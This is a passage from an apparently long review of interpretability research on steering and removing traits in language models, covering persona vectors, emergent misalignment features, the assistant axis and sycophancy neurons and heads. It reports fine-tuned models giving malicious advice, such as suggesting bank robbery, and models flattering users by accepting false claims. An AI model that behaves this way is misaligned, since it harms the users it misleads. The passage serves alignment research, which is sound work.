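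Steering *towards* the trait during fine-tuning worked better. Suppose fitting the bad data requires activations to move 3 units along the evil direction. Ordinary training would change the weights until they produced that shift. If the researchers add the shift themselves during training, the weights need to change much less along that direction, and the added shift disappears when the researchers stop steering. Anthropic calls this preventative steering, and found that it limited the change in character with little or no loss on MMLU. It can't help with a finished model that already has the trait. MMLU is also a poor test of whether a character trait can be separated from the rest of a model's character, since a model could lose its tact or sense of humour and still answer as many exam questions correctly.

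### Which traits resist steering

Most early work on persona vectors covered a handful of traits. Zeng and colleagues tested 53, covering general personality, the manner of a therapist or a primary school teacher, and the behaviour of an AI agent completing tasks. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering, and again with the strongest steering they used. They called a trait *natural* if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A trait was *steerable* if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. It was *intractable* if it started below 70 and barely changed, or if they could not extract a usable vector.

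| Domain | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17 traits) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General personality (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Teacher (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering changed exaggerated styles the most. Hyperbole ranked first in both models, and the top five also included sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b and hallucination in Qwen. Patience, trustworthiness and resourcefulness hardly changed, mostly because the models already scored highly on them. *PERSONA* (2026) found the same pattern, with steering raising one model's carelessness by 81 points and its dependability by 0.2.

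Zeng and colleagues' audit did not systematically test subtracting the vector, which is the test that matters for removing a trait the model already shows. They also ran no random controls, so some of the increase in hyperbole or impoliteness could be an effect that any large disturbance would have on a model. (Moskvoretskii and colleagues did run random and shuffled controls for the four traits they studied.) Zeng and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own answers.

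The researchers could not extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the evil examples, so they extracted one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original. The original's evil score then averaged 62 out of 100, although the answers varied enormously, and in some of them the model's reasoning identified where the response was heading and the model changed course. A developer trying to remove a trait therefore can't conclude that a model lacks it just because the standard method finds no direction for it.

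### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of steering, which predates persona vectors, used a feature found with a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic had found millions of such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that became active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024 the company amplified that feature and let the public talk to the resulting model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model would suggest spending $10 on the bridge's toll, and its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it tended to describe the bridge.

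This was a thematic fixation much like the goblins, but Anthropic produced it deliberately and without training. It shows that a single feature can be sufficient for a fixation, at least in the weak sense that setting the feature to some value produces the behaviour. The feature was active in conversations about pocket money and love stories, where it would normally have been inactive, so the experiment does not show what the feature does at ordinary values.

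It also does not show that a fixation acquired in training depends on such a feature. Anthropic's researchers produced a fixation by turning up a feature they had already found, whereas a developer with a goblin problem has to work back from the fixation to its cause. Training might have raised the scores of creature words in the last few layers, strengthened a general taste for whimsy, or made small changes to hundreds of features. In each case the model would presumably still have a goblin feature, and turning it up would still produce goblins, but turning it off might leave the habit mostly unchanged.

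To find out, a researcher would have to train a disposition into a model, look for the features that became more active, and suppress them. OpenAI did something close to this with emergent misalignment.

### Persona features for emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the models' activations before and after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased on 44 test questions, steered with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment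 most.

The strongest feature, called the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although misalignment scores were still zero. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* reports similar features in other models, including some for villains and gaslighting.

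Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters from the text they read in early training. Fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the characters likely to give it, and those characters also do other bad things. This would explain how such narrow training can have broad effects.

However, the disposition involves more than one feature. Six of the other nine features related to sarcasm or satire. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while one of the sarcasm features reduced its accuracy. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no model's misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. "Misaligned" seems to describe several overlapping dispositions.

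The evidence that the fine-tuned models' misalignment depends on these features is also weaker than it looks. Steering against a feature can push its value past zero. If the value is 2 and a researcher subtracts 10, the result is −8, and the improvement may come from the strong push in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that had become less active after the bad training. Restoring one of them, which is most active at the start of the assistant's replies, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. Yet many of the features that worked best as remedies did little harm when OpenAI suppressed them in the original model. So a push along a direction can cure misalignment even if the loss of that direction would not have caused it.

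Ordinary retraining also worked. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. It then gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. This result calls for some caution, because models that Dubiński and colleagues later retrained also passed the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data.

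### Attributing an answer to a feature

The features that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. For this reason Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Let d be the feature's direction, a the activation at some token of the prompt, and ā the average activation over many prompts. Let L be the loss on the answer, which is higher the less probable the model finds it. If the feature's value a·d were replaced by its average ā·d, the loss would change by approximately

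δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

where g is the gradient, which describes how L responds to small changes in a. For example, if g·d = −0.2 and the feature is 3 above its average, then δ = 0.6, so without the feature's extra activity the answer would have been less probable. A researcher can compute this for all two million features at once, whereas actually replacing each value would take two million runs of the model. The price is that the estimate assumes the gradient stays roughly constant over the whole change.

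Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared good and bad answers to the same prompts and ranked features by the difference in δ. They did this in a misaligned model and in one that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activity did, and their average effect was larger.

Amplifying one feature raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, in both cases more than any other feature tested. It is most active on heated political argument, and answers steered with it are aggressive and extreme, so it is called the provocative feature. The overlap between malice and flattery is surprising, although agreeing too enthusiastically with someone's beliefs does involve some lack of restraint.

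This complicates the idea that each trait has its own direction. Wang and colleagues found several features that contribute to one disposition, and here a single feature contributes to two. Removing the provocative feature might help with both problems, but it would probably also make the model worse at writing a fiery speech.

### The assistant axis

Another approach is to map a model's characters together and see which directions stand out. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, including gamers, oracles and ghosts. For each role, they collected up to 1,200 answers and averaged the activations from those that were in character. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

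Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and consultants and reviewers were at the other, where the model's ordinary assistant persona was almost at the extreme. In a similar analysis of 240 traits, the main direction ran from conscientious and calm to flippant and bitter.

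Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as a model's average activation as the ordinary assistant minus its average activation across the roles it plays. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to identify fully with an assigned role. For example, when told that it was a debugger, Qwen 3 32B introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Even without steering, models drifted away from the assistant end in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical discussions about AI, though they stayed near it when helping with code.

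To prevent this drift, Lu and colleagues used a gentler form of steering called activation capping:

h ← h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum value allowed for v·h. With τ = 5, an activation with v·h = 3 gets 2 units added along the axis, while one with v·h = 7 is unchanged. In two of the models, capping 8 to 16 layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The best of many settings was chosen using these same tests, so the true benefit may be somewhat smaller. Still, steering seems to harm a model's abilities less if it leaves ordinary activations unchanged.

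Around 40% of the harmful answers remained. This may be because the axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character, but gives much less information about which character it has adopted. A model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant along the axis as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

This dominant direction also makes other trait vectors harder to interpret, much as a few strong patterns did with the maps in lesion network mapping. An assistant has to leave its usual character to be evil, bitter or flippant, so the vectors for these traits may partly measure that change in character. OpenAI found that steering against its assistant feature made answers more whimsical, so a "whimsy" vector might partly be a vector for not being the assistant. A researcher could check by removing the component along the assistant axis and testing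 whether the rest of the vector still has its effect.

### Trait directions form early

Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in Gemma 2 27B before and after its training as an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked much further back, by extracting vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during OLMo-3's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Usable vectors appeared after just 0.22% of it. They may have existed even earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherent answers. (Humour came much later than evil and was still weak at the end.)

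Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. Training on people's preferences between answers weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors more than the other stages did, but didn't eliminate it. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most of the early vectors also steered the finished assistant, but the evil ones had almost no effect.

This suggests that fine-tuning often strengthens a trait that the model could already portray. If so, the model probably uses the direction for other things too. A model needs some representation of malice to predict what a villain will say next, and deleting that representation might well make it worse at writing fiction or recognising threats.

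The same study gives a reason to doubt that a trait has a unique direction. The earliest vectors steered the same trait as the final ones, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees. (For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the overlap v·u.) The early vector may work only through the part it shares with the final one, which would fit the fact that later vectors generally worked better. But the rest of the early vector, which makes up 91% of its squared length, might contribute too. In that case, the model could still express the trait after the final direction was removed. The content of the vectors also changed as training went on. The evil answers used to compute them contained more sadism, and the sycophantic ones became less evasive.

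### Are trait directions separate from one another?

If trait directions are nearly at right angles, removing one should do little damage to the others. Some studies suggest that they are. *PERSONA* treats vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) as approximately orthogonal and combines them by adding and subtracting. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports an average overlap between trait vectors of 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B, with more overlap in two Qwen models. An overlap of 0.09 is about six times the typical overlap between two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, but removing one trait direction would still take away less than 1% of the other's squared length.

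A signed average can hide overlaps, though, because positive and negative values cancel. If one pair of traits overlaps by 0.5 and another by −0.5, the average is zero, even though the traits in each pair are not separate. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that large overlaps are common. If 240 trait directions all lay within 19 dimensions, the lower bound given earlier implies an average squared overlap of about 0.05, or a typical overlap of 0.22, though real vectors are not confined so strictly. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites Bhandari and colleagues, who found that the Big Five directions were geometrically dependent, and Frising and Balcells, who found that such directions were better at detecting personality traits than at producing them.

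Some traits may not be single directions. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) splits empathy into three mechanisms, each with its own vector, and measures how much the vectors overlap by subtracting from each the part that the other two can account for.

Even orthogonal vectors can interfere with each other, because later layers do not simply add up their inputs. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of their general personality traits. Both traits came through in 64 pairs. In 67, one trait dominated and the other fell by more than 20 points, and in the remaining 40 both fell by that much. All 40 of these pairs combined two steerable traits, and none included a trait that the model already showed strongly. Zeng and colleagues used both vectors at full strength, so some pairs may have failed just because the total disturbance was too large.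 Some traits also conflict, and a model can't be expected to be very somber and very humorous at the same time. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that traits can be adjusted independently.

Overall, the evidence suggests that trait directions are distinct enough to steer with, but overlap too much to remove safely without checking. The overlap is probably largest between similar traits, which are the ones a developer would most want to separate. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel throughout pretraining.

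### The same trait under another persona

Nearly all of these vectors come from a model in its ordinary assistant character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that when vectors were extracted while the model played other characters, the direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, changed with the character. The changes were consistent and corresponded to differences in how well the vectors detected the trait and how they steered behaviour. A vector extracted from the assistant may therefore work less well when the model is playing another character, which is often when an unwanted trait appears.

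In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found more in common between characters. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, and trained a linear probe (a direction fitted to predict an outcome from activations) to predict its preferences. When the model played an evil character, its preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. But the assistant's probe, applied to the evil character's activations, still correlated at +0.24 with the evil character's own preferences. The probe apparently tracked something like "what the current character likes", though 0.24 is a weak correlation. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other moved the share of choices favouring the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six characters.

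These findings are compatible, because a general sense of liking could be common to all characters while assertiveness takes a different form in each. Even the shared direction's effect depended on the character. In open-ended conversation, adding it made the evil character more evil but did not measurably change how evil the assistant was. A developer who tested the direction only on the assistant would therefore miss its effect on the evil character.

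The direction can also vary with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracted a vector for the assistant character in several languages and compared each with the English one. The average overlap was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text, 0.86 for a middle group and 0.71 for languages with little. At an overlap of 0.71, removing the English direction would leave about half of the squared length of the other language's vector.

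This is a serious problem for excision, which requires the trait to be absent in all contexts. ChatGPT mentioned goblins most often under its Nerdy persona, and a direction extracted from its default answers might have missed much of the habit there. A developer could extract directions for the trait under many personas and in many languages, then remove them all. But each additional direction increases the risk of damaging something else, and weight edits aimed at a whole persona subspace have failed to remove a persona. A direction also doesn't show which weights produce activity along it, so some researchers have looked for sycophancy in particular attention heads instead.

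## Do a few neurons or attention heads carry a trait?

Attention heads and MLP neurons are the obvious places to look for a trait, because a researcher can remove one without changing the weights of the others. If a few of them produced a trait, a small edit would be enough to remove it. Most research on this question concerns sycophancy, which is easy to provoke with a false claim.

### Finding candidates and testing them

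Nobody can test every combination of several hundred thousand neurons, so researchers start with a shortlist. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, draw one up for sycophancy as follows:

1. Ask the model a question with a false premise ("The capital of France is London, right?") and a matching question with a true one.
2. Record how much each neuron's activity differs between the two. Call this Δa.
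3. Calculate from the weights how much one unit of the neuron's activity raises the score of "No" over "Yes" as the first word of the answer. Call this c.
4. Rank the neurons by the size of c × Δa.

A neuron with c = 0.5 that is 3 units more active for the false premise adds 1.5 to the gap between "No" and "Yes", while a neuron with c = 0 adds nothing even if it is 10 units more active.

The score measures only a neuron's direct effect on one word, so Liu and colleagues then test the top candidates by setting their output lists to zero, which is a permanent weight edit. In Qwen3-4B, the ranking produced 50 neurons for each of eight behaviours. Removing all 50 had no effect for six of the behaviours, including maths and the choice between English and Chinese. For sycophancy, one of the two exceptions, it shrank the gap between "No" and "Yes" by 80%.

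Removing any part of a model disturbs it, so some of the change may not depend on which neurons or heads a researcher chose. A matched random control estimates this part of the change by removing randomly chosen components instead. The estimate depends on which properties the random components share with the selected ones. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, silenced 24 attention heads in Mistral-7B that seemed important for sycophancy, which moved the score for agreeing relative to disagreeing by 0.45. Silencing 24 random heads moved it by only 0.01, but silencing random heads with equally large output weights moved it by 0.31. About two-thirds of the effect might therefore come from removing any heads with large output weights. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the selected heads moved the score by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for random heads matched in this way.

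### Twenty neurons in Qwen3.5-2B

The strongest case for localization comes from Qwen3.5-2B, a small model. Liu and colleagues asked it 30 factual questions and followed each correct answer with "Are you sure?" and a suggested wrong answer. The model gave in on 11 of the 30 (36.7%). After they removed 20 of its roughly 147,000 MLP neurons, it gave in on none, and replies that had been apologies now began "Yes, I am absolutely sure." With only 30 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. Removing random neurons had almost no effect on another behaviour they tested, but their main sycophancy results don't include this comparison. Still, random damage would rarely make a model both more confident and more accurate.

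The edit also removed a useful behaviour, correcting false claims. On 200 prompts built from common misconceptions, removing just ten neurons cut the share of false claims that the model corrected from 51.5% to zero.

This loss came in steps. The intact model corrected 14 of 16 false claims. It corrected 13 after losing one neuron and 9 after losing two, stayed at 9 through the fourth, then fell to 4 after the fifth and stayed there through the tenth. The first two neurons apparently work together, because the model made one fewer correction with only the first removed, two fewer with only the second removed and five fewer with both removed. Liu and colleagues were testing whether the model corrected false claims, not whether it gave way to pressure. The size of the steps is also uncertain. When they repeated the test on random halves of the same 16 claims, the model made no corrections after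 losing five neurons in any of five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 4 it made on the full set.

Their explanation is that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever claim was just made, so it corrects a user's false statement but also backs away from its own correct answer.

A simpler explanation also fits these results. Liu and colleagues selected these neurons because they push the model towards "No" over "Yes", so removing them should make the model say "Yes" more often. "Yes" is the right reply to "Are you sure?" and the wrong one to "The capital of France is London, right?" The edited model began its answer to the London question by agreeing, then said that the capital of France is Paris. If this explanation is right, the edit changed the model's opening word more than its deference to users. Doubling the output of the ten neurons raised the correction rate from 52% to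 88%, but all 200 prompts contained a false claim, so a model that said "No" to everything would also score well. A better test would use a challenge to which "yes" means giving in, such as "Isn't it London?"

Under either explanation, "sycophancy neurons" would be a poor name for them, for the same reason that "Donkey Kong transistors" was.

### What two models can show about scale

The result was less complete in Qwen3-4B, where removing 50 neurons reduced capitulation from 60% to 16.7%. The edited model still hedged, whereas the smaller one had become blunt. Larger models may spread sycophancy over more of the network, which would fit Liu and colleagues' prediction that smaller models concentrate a behaviour in fewer neurons.

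Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two differ in more than size. Qwen3-4B is from an older generation and had different training. Each model also answered only 30 questions, and chance would produce a gap as large as zero remaining failures against five about one time in twenty.

Liu and colleagues' survey of five Qwen models suggests that the difference comes from training rather than size. They measured how much the last layer adds to the choice between yes and no, relative to what earlier layers have contributed, because removing neurons tends to work better where this ratio is high. The ratio was 0.34 in Qwen3.5-2B and 0.32 in Qwen3.5-4B, which belong to the same generation, but 0.57 in Qwen3-4B. In two older models, it was 1.06 at 7 billion weights and 0.23 at 14 billion. Qwen3.5-4B would have been a much fairer comparison for Qwen3.5-2B.

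Another of their findings suggests that these neurons may not be where training stored a behaviour. They compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after its training as an assistant, and all the sizeable changes were in the weights of the attention layers. The weights of the 50 neurons their method picked out were not among those that had changed. Assistant training seems to have routed a signal through existing neurons.

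### Retraining 3% of the neurons

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to correct neurons linked to sycophancy instead of removing them. They trained a classifier to recognise sycophancy from sparse autoencoder features, and traced its largest weights back to about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They then fine-tuned only those neurons on answers that resisted the user's false beliefs. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose a sycophantic answer over a neutral one.

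| Subject | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

Sycophancy rose on politics in both models, according to O'Brien and colleagues' own figures, although they say it fell on all three subjects. The scores near 50% are also ambiguous, because a model picking answers at random would get 50%. On a separate test, both models became more willing to accept delusional statements.

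None of the comparisons retrained randomly chosen neurons. The closest one selected neurons using a different classifier, trained on the raw activations. The two classifiers gave their largest weights to very different neurons, but the results in the smaller model were similar (50.3, 54.0 and 86.4). The fine-tuning examples may therefore have mattered more than the choice of neurons. Even if retraining had fully corrected the habit, it would not have shown where the habit was located, because training can build a correction in neurons that had nothing to do with the original problem.

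### Heads that sycophancy shares with lying

Attention heads look more promising, but a head can carry information about a trait without causing it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could read information about sycophancy from only a small subset of heads in Gemma-3, mostly in the middle layers. Any one of those heads might promote sycophancy, oppose it or do neither.

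Pandey gave twelve open models two kinds of prompt. In one, a user proposed an answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. In the other, the model judged whether a statement was true or false. For each kind of prompt, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output changed when the proposed answer was wrong. In Gemma-2-2B, the two lists had 13 of their top 15 heads in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

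Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, when it should have fallen if those heads produced flattery. A developer who deleted the heads most involved in sycophancy would therefore have made this model much more sycophantic. Accuracy on true-or-false statements hardly changed (69% before, 70% after), which is one half of a double dissociation. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, and that the model often agrees despite it.

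The pattern does not hold everywhere. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads *lowered* sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Its true-or-false accuracy stayed at 50%, but guessing would give the same score. Some of the same heads were involved in agreement about opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but they wrote along a nearly perpendicular direction. Silencing them had small effects, which were positive in some models and negative in others. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also finds that sycophancy isn't uniform. It distinguishes three modes and tests 96 heads, of which 26 mattered disproportionately for one mode and none did for the other two.

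Training can suppress sycophancy while leaving the shared heads in place. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but different later training. Agreement with false claims fell from 39% in Llama-3.1 to 3.5% in Llama-3.3, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

In these larger models, different kinds of ablation gave different answers. Pandey tried three on Llama-3.1-70B:

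- *Mean ablation* replaced the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages. Sycophancy rose by 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of random heads.
- *Projection ablation* removed the sycophancy direction from the residual stream. Sycophancy rose by 10.5 points.
- *Activation patching* took the shared heads' outputs from a prompt where the user was right and inserted them where the user was wrong. This closed 13% of the gap between the two cases, compared with less than 1% for random heads.

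Pandey's explanation is redundancy. The 57 heads are about 1% of the model's 5,120, and if other heads write the same signal, much of it remains after the 57 are mean-ablated. Projection ablation removes the signal whichever component wrote it, and patching adds a signal rather than removing one.

This is plausible, but it weakens the case for the heads. If projection ablation works regardless of the source, its success is evidence about the direction and only weak evidence about these 57 heads. Patching the heads also left 87% of the gap open. The failure of mean ablation is uncertain too, because its confidence interval ran from −10 to +17 points, which includes the 10.5 points that projection ablation produced. In Llama-3.3-70B, mean ablation added 3 points and projection ablation added 27. Pandey attributes the smaller figure to the model's low starting rate, but the expected change was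 a rise, and the 27-point increase shows that the low rate left room for one.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a network can also change what they contribute when an earlier part is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 7 billion weights the beginnings of factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In one example, replacing the output of layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it had in the intact model. Across the middle layers, changes like this in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

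Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads:

self-repair = (change in the right word's score) − (change in the head's own direct contribution)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair occurred on ordinary text in several families of models, but it was incomplete and erratic, and for some words removing a head improved the prediction.

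Part of this self-repair comes from rescaling. Before computing its final scores, a network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division scales up what remains. Suppose a head contributed 0.3 to the correct word's score of 15. Removing it would lower the score to 14.7, but a 2% increase in scaling would bring it back to about 14.99. Rushing and Nanda think rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

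Removing heads one at a time can also miss backup heads, which take over when the heads that normally perform a task are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied eight known backups among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Importance scores from removing single heads barely distinguished the backups from other heads (0.60, where 0.5 is guessing), but they did so very well (0.94) when the researchers first removed the three heads that normally perform the task.

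*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair involves no backup. Suppose that part A adds 5 to a score and a later part always subtracts 60% of whatever A adds, for a net gain of 2. Removing A also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 rather than 5. Nothing has replaced A; the later part is a counterweight that was already operating in the intact model. In a well-studied naming task, all seven heads that fitted this account were counterweights.

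*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten attention heads from a small model, Pythia-410M, one after another. As more heads were removed, the backups contributed more, while an opposing influence faded almost to nothing.

Either mechanism can hide what a component normally does. With a backup, a component can produce nearly all of a behaviour in the intact model and still look dispensable when removed. With a counterweight, the small drop after removal fairly measures the component's net contribution but hides two large, opposing contributions.

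These experiments concern facts and names, not traits, but sycophancy probably has backups too. *Gotta Catch them all* identifies three heads that can substitute for one another, and a search that removes one head at a time could easily underestimate the importance of all three. Removing heads in groups would reveal them, but 96 heads form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 groups of three, so researchers need some idea of which groups to try.

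### Steering and ordinary sycophancy take different routes

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested how much of a model's ordinary sycophancy passes through its persona vector. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions under two instructions, one to be sycophantic and one not to be, and measured how strongly the model preferred a sycophantic answer to a normal one. At layer 20, they then replaced part of the activation from the sycophantic run, h⁺, with the matching part from the other run, h⁻. For the persona vector v alone, the replacement is

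h′ = h⁺ + vvᵀ(h⁻ − h⁺)

which changes the coordinate along v and nothing else.

| Replaced at layer 20 | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
|---|---|
| The coordinate along v | 29.73% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.51% |
| The whole activation | 80.80% |

The rows come from three separate interventions, so they are not parts of one total. Almost 30% is a lot for one coordinate among thousands, but more of the effect passes through the others. Replacing the whole activation still leaves nearly a fifth of the effect, presumably because the researchers replaced it only at the answer's tokens, so later layers could still use the instruction in the prompt. An edit that neutralised only this coordinate would probably leave most of the sycophancy.

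They also traced the connections, or edges, that carry one component's output to another. Unrestricted steering with the persona vector lowered the model's sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100. Steering lowered the score almost as much, to 39.4, when it could act only through 2,998 selected edges, about 4% of those available. It had almost no effect through a random set of edges (79.7).

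Ordinary sycophancy needed many more edges. When the researchers kept 9,776 edges at their values from the sycophantic run and set the rest to their values from the non-sycophantic run, the score was only 27.4, compared with 82.0 for the intact model. With 99,979 edges, the score reached 75.1, close to the normal 80.5. The counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the steering search covered only the later layers, while this one covered the whole network. Refusal, the other behaviour in the study, needed fewer edges.

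Producing sycophancy took tens of thousands of edges, but disrupting it took far fewer. Removing 50 high-ranking edges lowered the score from 80.2 to 45.9, while removing 50 random ones lowered it to 72.0. This is another reason for caution about the 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, because even if they matter for sycophancy, they may be only a few vulnerable points in a much larger mechanism.

### What small groups of neurons do

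Some behaviours come from small groups of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found that about 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough to produce this behaviour. When they held every other MLP neuron at its average activity, the model still preferred "are" to "is" after "The parents" about as strongly as before. When they instead held only those 200 at their averages, the preference almost vanished.

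Their result depended on dividing the MLP's contribution into neurons. When they divided it into the coordinates of the MLP's output instead, they needed about 100 times as many units. A function can therefore look diffuse because of how a researcher has divided the network.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups of neurons without deciding beforehand what each group should do. They recorded which neurons most influenced the prediction of the next word in ten million passages and grouped those that kept appearing together. They then checked on new text whether removing a group changed the prediction, and whether the group could stand in for nearly all the other MLP neurons in its layers. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed both tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of prompts,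 compared with 3% for random groups.

One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, but removing all of them changed the predictions drastically. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Because of it, a researcher who removes one neuron at a time can miss even a very compact mechanism.

Of the groups the researchers classified, 42% completed common phrases and 20% suppressed particular words. Others handled formatting or grammar, or promoted the vocabulary of a topic such as football. None of the eight classes was a character trait, but this is only weak evidence that traits are diffuse. The researchers chose the classes themselves, and the passages came from educational pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, where flattery is rare. Their method also examines one word at a time, so it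 would probably miss a disposition that slightly shifts thousands of word choices.

The classes suggest that a verbal tic might be easier to remove than a trait. A group of neurons can promote football vocabulary, and a habit of saying "goblin" resembles that more than sycophancy does, so removing a few dozen neurons might suppress the habit. The effect on mentions of raccoons and ogres would depend on whether one group promoted all the creatures or each had its own.

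## What does exact erasure of a concept remove?

Projecting a direction out of the residual stream removes a signal regardless of which attention head wrote it. But a trait may involve more than one direction, so researchers need a way to tell when they have removed enough of them. Concept erasure provides an exact standard, which is met when no classifier of a given kind can recover the concept from the edited activations.

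Most of this research is about gender rather than character. Someone who uses a language model to screen job applications may want it to ignore an applicant's gender, and researchers can test an edit on large sets of biographies labelled by gender and profession.

### Hiding gender in word embeddings

Much of the early work used word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its component along the direction from "she" to "he". For words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse", they set that component to zero, which removed the bias completely by their own measure.

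Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested what remained after the edit by clustering the 1,000 words that had the strongest gender associations before it. An algorithm given no labels sorted these words into two clusters that matched their original associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on the edited vectors of 1,000 words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

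The edit made "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she" but left it close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one component hardly changes the distances between most words. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. The same could happen with a trait. If a developer measures whimsy along one direction and then deletes that direction, the measured whimsy will be zero no matter how whimsical the model still is.

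### From dozens of projections to one

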